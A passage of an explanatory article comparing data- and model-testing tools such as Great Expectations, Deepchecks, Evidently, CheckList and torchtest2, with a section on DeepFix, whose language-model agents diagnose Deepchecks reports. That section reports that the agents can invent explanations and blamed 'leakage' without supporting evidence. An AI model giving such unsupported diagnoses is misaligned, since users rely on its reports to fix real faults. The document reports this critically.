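Great Expectations and TensorFlow Data Validation check data before it reaches a model. torchtest2 tests the model's code before training. Deepchecks, Giskard and Evidently test trained models and their data, while CheckList tests how a text model responds to sentences written for the test. The table compares four of these tools.

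| Tool | Input | Data types | Ready-made tests | Licence and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Expectations | Data and the user's rules | Tables in pandas, Spark or SQL | Many types of rule, for the user to choose and set | Open source; version 1.25.0 released November 2026 |
| Deepchecks | Data, plus a model for some checks | Tables; images and text in beta | Whole suites | AGPL; last release December 2024 |
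| Evidently | An older dataset and a newer one | Mainly tables | Drift tests with default limits | Open source; a 2026 review covered version 0.7.3 |
| torchtest2 | A PyTorch model and one batch of data | Whatever the model accepts | 18 checks in one call | Open source; introduced October 2026 |

### Rules for data pipelines

Users of Great Expectations write "expectations", which are rules about the structure and content of data. The bank might require that every loan record includes an income, or that every repayment date falls after the date of the loan. The software runs the rules on each new batch of data and produces a report in plain language. Rules can also have conditions. An example in Great Expectations' *Changelog* requires a shipping date only in rows where the end date is after the start date.

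The same rule can run on a pandas table in a computer's memory, on Spark (which spreads work over many machines) or inside an SQL database. This suits a bank with more records than one computer can hold. Deepchecks' tabular checks work on pandas tables, so the bank would first have to extract a sample.

The same rule can give different results on different systems. Until version 1.25.0, a rule requiring one column to exceed another counted rows with missing values as failures in pandas but not in SQL. The same release fixed a bug that let a column of falling values pass a test for rising values. The column stored whole numbers from 0 to 255 and could not represent negative ones, so a drop from 5 to 3 was calculated as a change of +254 instead of −2.

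TensorFlow Data Validation reduces the work of writing rules. According to *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), it generates a schema, a description of what the data should look like, from earlier datasets. Once a user approves the schema, the tool compares each new dataset with it and suggests a fix for each anomaly. This works well for a model that the bank retrains every week. Approval matters because a schema generated from faulty data would describe the fault as normal.

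Both approaches would probably miss the bank's problem with reminder letters, because a count of letters can have the right type, a sensible range and no missing values, and still reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

### Chorev's comparison with Great Expectations

In August 2022 a commenter on Product Hunt asked how Deepchecks differed from Great Expectations. Chorev called Great Expectations "a great tool" and said the two differed in their intended users, how much configuration they needed, and the kinds of data they handled. Most of what she said still holds, though she was comparing it with her own product.

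Great Expectations and Deepchecks differ more in their tasks than in their users' job titles. She said Great Expectations was for data engineers, who often work where there is no machine learning, while Deepchecks was for data scientists working on a model. Her description of Great Expectations is too narrow, since its README listed both data science and data engineering teams among its users. But the uses listed there, such as validating data from vendors and testing data after a transformation, all concern data and not models.

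Chorev also said that Great Expectations worked well once thoroughly configured, whereas Deepchecks aimed to give good results immediately. This difference has probably grown. Older versions of Great Expectations had "data assistants" (mentioned in release notes collected by PyUp) that could draft rules from existing data. The developers deprecated the component behind them, RuleBasedProfiler, in version 1.0.0 and later removed it. Users of the open-source library must now choose their own rules and limits.

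That work does let people test for things that Deepchecks' ready-made suites don't cover, though. A bank employee may know that loans from one branch never exceed a certain sum, and can write a rule to check this. The suites also come with default limits that may not suit the bank.

Her last distinction was that Deepchecks was "also built for unstructured data", such as images and text, though she noted that this was still in progress. Deepchecks later added support for both. Great Expectations still runs its rules on pandas, Spark and SQL, and *Great Expectations*, a guide from the pipeline software company ZenML, describes it as a tool for tabular data.

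Chorev's example of a check that makes sense only in machine learning was "conflicting labels", which looks for similar rows with different labels. Suppose 100 past borrowers have identical entries in every feature, and 70 of them repaid. A model that uses only those features must give all 100 the same prediction, so it can be right about at most 70. The conflict may come from a labelling mistake, or the table may lack a column that distinguishes the borrowers. An engineer who only wanted an accurate record of the loans would have no reason to object to these rows.

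Great Expectations can do a version of this check, but the user has to build it. It accepts rules written as SQL queries, so an analyst could group the rows by all their features and return every group with more than one label. That query would find only exact matches, while Chorev spoke of similar ones. The tool's ready-made rule for duplicates across several columns would not work, because it would also flag borrowers with identical features who all repaid.

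The two packages now differ more in upkeep than on any of Chorev's points. Both projects changed hands in May 2026. Great Expectations (2026) announced on 6 May that FICO, the credit-scoring company, would take over its hosted service, GX Cloud, which closed to the public from 1 June. In the same announcement, it named the data-integration company Fivetran as the new steward of its open-source library. A week later, Fivetran (2026) said it intended to support the library's maintenance and community. The Deepchecks deal, announced six days later, came with no such promise.

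Great Expectations has stayed active since. It had three releases between 7 October and 12 November 2026. One added support for Python 3.14, and the latest included work from six first-time contributors. A team choosing a package today to check basic rules about tables has good reason to prefer Great Expectations.

### Tools for trained models

The tool Evidently overlaps with Deepchecks more than Great Expectations does. It compares a reference dataset, usually the training data, with a newer one. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja, 2024) counts 12 methods for comparing numerical columns. Some are statistical tests, which flag a column when a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Others measure the distance between the old and new data in a column and flag the column when that distance exceeds 0.1.

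Testing each of 20 unchanged, independent columns at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of flagging at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). To guard against such false alarms, Evidently raises an alarm for the whole dataset only when more than half the columns have drifted. But if the bank's web form corrupted only the income column, the report would flag that column without raising the dataset alarm.

In public code, people seem to use Evidently mainly for monitoring and Deepchecks mainly for validation. Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, examined non-tutorial GitHub projects with at least ten stars. They found 23 that used Evidently, 21 of them to monitor live models. Of the five that used Deepchecks, four used it to check data integrity, four used it to validate models, and none used its monitoring features or ran it in GitHub's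 automated workflows.

Three of the five Deepchecks projects also used Evidently, so their developers apparently saw the two as complementary. Evidently also measures conflicting labels, so Chorev's example does not distinguish Deepchecks from every alternative. Five projects are too few to reveal much about typical use, and companies' private code may be quite different.

Giskard, like Deepchecks, tests data and trained models for problems such as drift, leakage and poor performance. CheckList takes another approach and tests a text model's behaviour on chosen inputs. It has three types of test, which the bank could apply to a model that sorts customers' messages into complaints and other mail:

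- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with an obvious answer. "You charged me twice and nobody will help" should count as a complaint.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing the customer's name.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the result a certain way. Adding "I am furious" should not make the message seem less like a complaint.

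Deepchecks' drift checks might show that this month's messages are longer than last month's, but they would not reveal that the model treats the same complaint differently when the customer's name changes. CheckList can reveal this even when the data hasn't drifted, provided someone thinks to test for it.

### Faults in the code of a model

Some faults are present before training starts. A neural network consists of layers, each with adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of examples, a program called the optimizer changes the parameters to reduce the error. Suppose a programmer creates the optimizer for an existing network, then replaces the network's last layer to suit a new task. The optimizer still holds the old layer's parameters, so the new layer keeps its random starting values. The program doesn't crash, and the error may even fall a little as the other layers adapt.

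A programmer can also define a layer and forget to call it. In both cases Deepchecks would test only the finished model, which might perform poorly. Its comparison of that model with a simpler one might suggest a fault but could not locate it.

In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) presents a tool for finding such mistakes before anyone pays for training. It takes a single batch of data and a model written in PyTorch, a popular neural network library. One of its 18 checks compares the model's parameters with the optimizer's list. Another runs one training step and looks for parameters that did not change. A third replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for the other examples stay the same.

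That third check found a bug in GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library. The code assigned some information from one image to parts of another, so a prediction could depend on which other images were in the batch.

Gwardys froze torchtest2 and ran it on 191 models from families not used in its development. He injected 17 types of bug, which produced 2,561 faulty models. torchtest2 detected 78% of them, compared with 48% for a monitor that watches the first training steps and 40% for the checks in the original torchtest library. Gwardys counted a detection only if the tool failed the faulty model and passed the healthy one. He did not measure Deepchecks because it does a different job.

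The tool also flagged 14 healthy models in at least one of three runs. Eight of these alarms reflected a real property of the model, though not always a mistake. Five were false, and one was caused by how Gwardys had shrunk the model for the test.

The 78% applies to bugs of the kinds torchtest2 looks for, which Gwardys chose himself. Real bugs are more varied. He also examined 28 PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum. Nine were silent bugs. torchtest2 could check for only three of those, and it flagged all three. In one of the other six, the code shuffled the inputs and labels separately. This is much like the mistake Chorev nearly deployed, and Deepchecks' performance checks can expose it. A team that trains neural networks could therefore use both tools.

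### Passing the reports to AI agents

A Deepchecks report identifies suspicious results, but the reader has to diagnose the cause. In *DeepFix*, Seydou and Sharma (2026) argue that people unfamiliar with data science find the reports hard to interpret, and that the reports don't explain how to fix the faults. Their open-source tool, DeepFix, passes the results to AI agents that try to explain them and suggest fixes.

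DeepFix first runs up to 80 checks on the user's computer: 44 for tables, 19 for text and 17 for images. It then sends a structured summary of the results, but not the raw data, to a server. There, three agents built on language models work in parallel. One examines statistics about the dataset, another interprets the Deepchecks results, and the third inspects the saved model. A fourth agent combines their findings, proposes causes, searches the web for relevant advice, and ranks the problems by severity and confidence.

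Seydou and Sharma report interviews, demonstrations and one consulting project, but they have not yet run a controlled experiment. In the consulting project, an unnamed company wanted to estimate food waste from photographs. DeepFix found that 75% of the labels in the test set did not occur in the training set. Label drift had a Cramér's V of 0.92, against a limit of 0.15. The images also differed between the two sets in brightness, contrast and colour, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.96 for blue.

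The agents sensibly recommended splitting the data again so that each label had a similar share in both sets, and taking the photographs in a standard way. Seydou and Sharma say that reaching the second recommendation by hand would have meant looking through hundreds of images. But Deepchecks had already produced the scores and flagged the failed conditions, and nobody gave the same report to a data scientist, so the case does not show how much the agents added. The agents also blamed "leakage", though the evidence listed for this shows only that the labels did not match.

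Seydou and Sharma plan to compare DeepFix with simpler methods, including fixed rules in place of language models, and run a study with 30 participants. They acknowledge that the agents can invent explanations and that a person still has to check the diagnosis. Some companies may object to sending even summary statistics to an outside AI provider, so DeepFix can work with a model on the company's own servers.

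### Independent comparisons

Independent reviews of these tools rarely include Deepchecks. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues, 2026) compared Great Expectations, Evidently, a Spark library called Deequ and three commercial products. The researchers found that the open-source tools detected exact duplicates but not near matches, such as two records for one customer with a misspelt surname. Great Expectations and Evidently also had no built-in way to combine rules with "or", for example to require either an email address or a phone number. The team worked from documentation and public code, so the study compares the tools' features but doesn't measure how many faults each tool catches.

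Müller and colleagues ran the tools they compared, Evidently, NannyML and Alibi Detect. One of their two datasets held 46,555 readings from a room where the ventilation system changed in May 2021. Carbon dioxide and temperature shifted afterwards, but occupancy patterns did not. Of the 11 Evidently methods that gave results, 10 detected the change in carbon dioxide and all 11 detected the change in temperature. Four also flagged occupancy, which the researchers counted as a mistake.

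Methods with the same name could give different results. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in Evidently and Alibi Detect found both changes. NannyML's version divides the newer data into chunks and flagged only a fifth of them for each variable. So a team that switches libraries can't assume its old limits will still work, even if it keeps the same method.

One weakness of the study is that Müller and colleagues decided which variables had drifted by examining the data themselves. In their second dataset, they counted a fall in average outdoor temperature from 6.24°C to 5.55°C as drift, but a tool that ignored such a small change might be more useful to the people running the building. A NannyML employee also criticised the comparison in *There's Data Drift, But Does It Matter?*, while admitting to a "super-biased lens".

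One comparison, the consultancy OCTO's tutorial *Let's code*, tests Deepchecks and eight other drift detectors, including Evidently and TensorFlow, on a public dataset about wine. OCTO introduced several kinds of drift into the data, so it knew what the detectors should find. But one dataset is a narrow basis for choosing a tool, and the tutorial covers only drift, not Deepchecks' checks for leakage, damaged data or weak performance.

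A fair test would give every tool the same datasets, some with known faults and some without, and count both misses and false alarms. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023), which proposes a way to write data rules automatically, shows how to do this with 2,000 sequences of data from Microsoft's recurring pipelines. A good method should accept the next genuine column in a sequence but reject a similar column put in its place. Each sequence has 20 substitutes, which gives 40,000 tests for missed faults. Another 60,000 tests check for false alarms.

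A comparison should count both the faults a tool catches and its false alarms, because a tool can improve one at the expense of the other. Suppose two tools check 100 faulty datasets and 100 sound ones. Tool A flags 90 of the faulty datasets and 60 of the sound ones, while tool B flags 70 and 5. A finds more faults (its recall is 90%, against 70% for B), but only 60% of its alarms are correct, compared with 93% of B's. A hospital might accept A's false alarms, but a small team that had to investigate every one might soon start ignoring them.

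The tests would also have to vary the number of rows, because large datasets alone would hide problems that appear in small batches. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* found that the population stability index, Deepchecks' original default for categorical data, often raised false alarms on small batches and became much steadier above about 200 rows.

The hardest part would be setting up the tools fairly. Great Expectations cannot find anything until somebody writes rules, and an expert who knew which faults to expect could write rules that caught them all. One solution would be to have a separate team configure each tool, give every team the same fault-free data and few hours, and add the faults only afterward. Running Deepchecks with its default settings as well would test Chorev's claim about immediate results.
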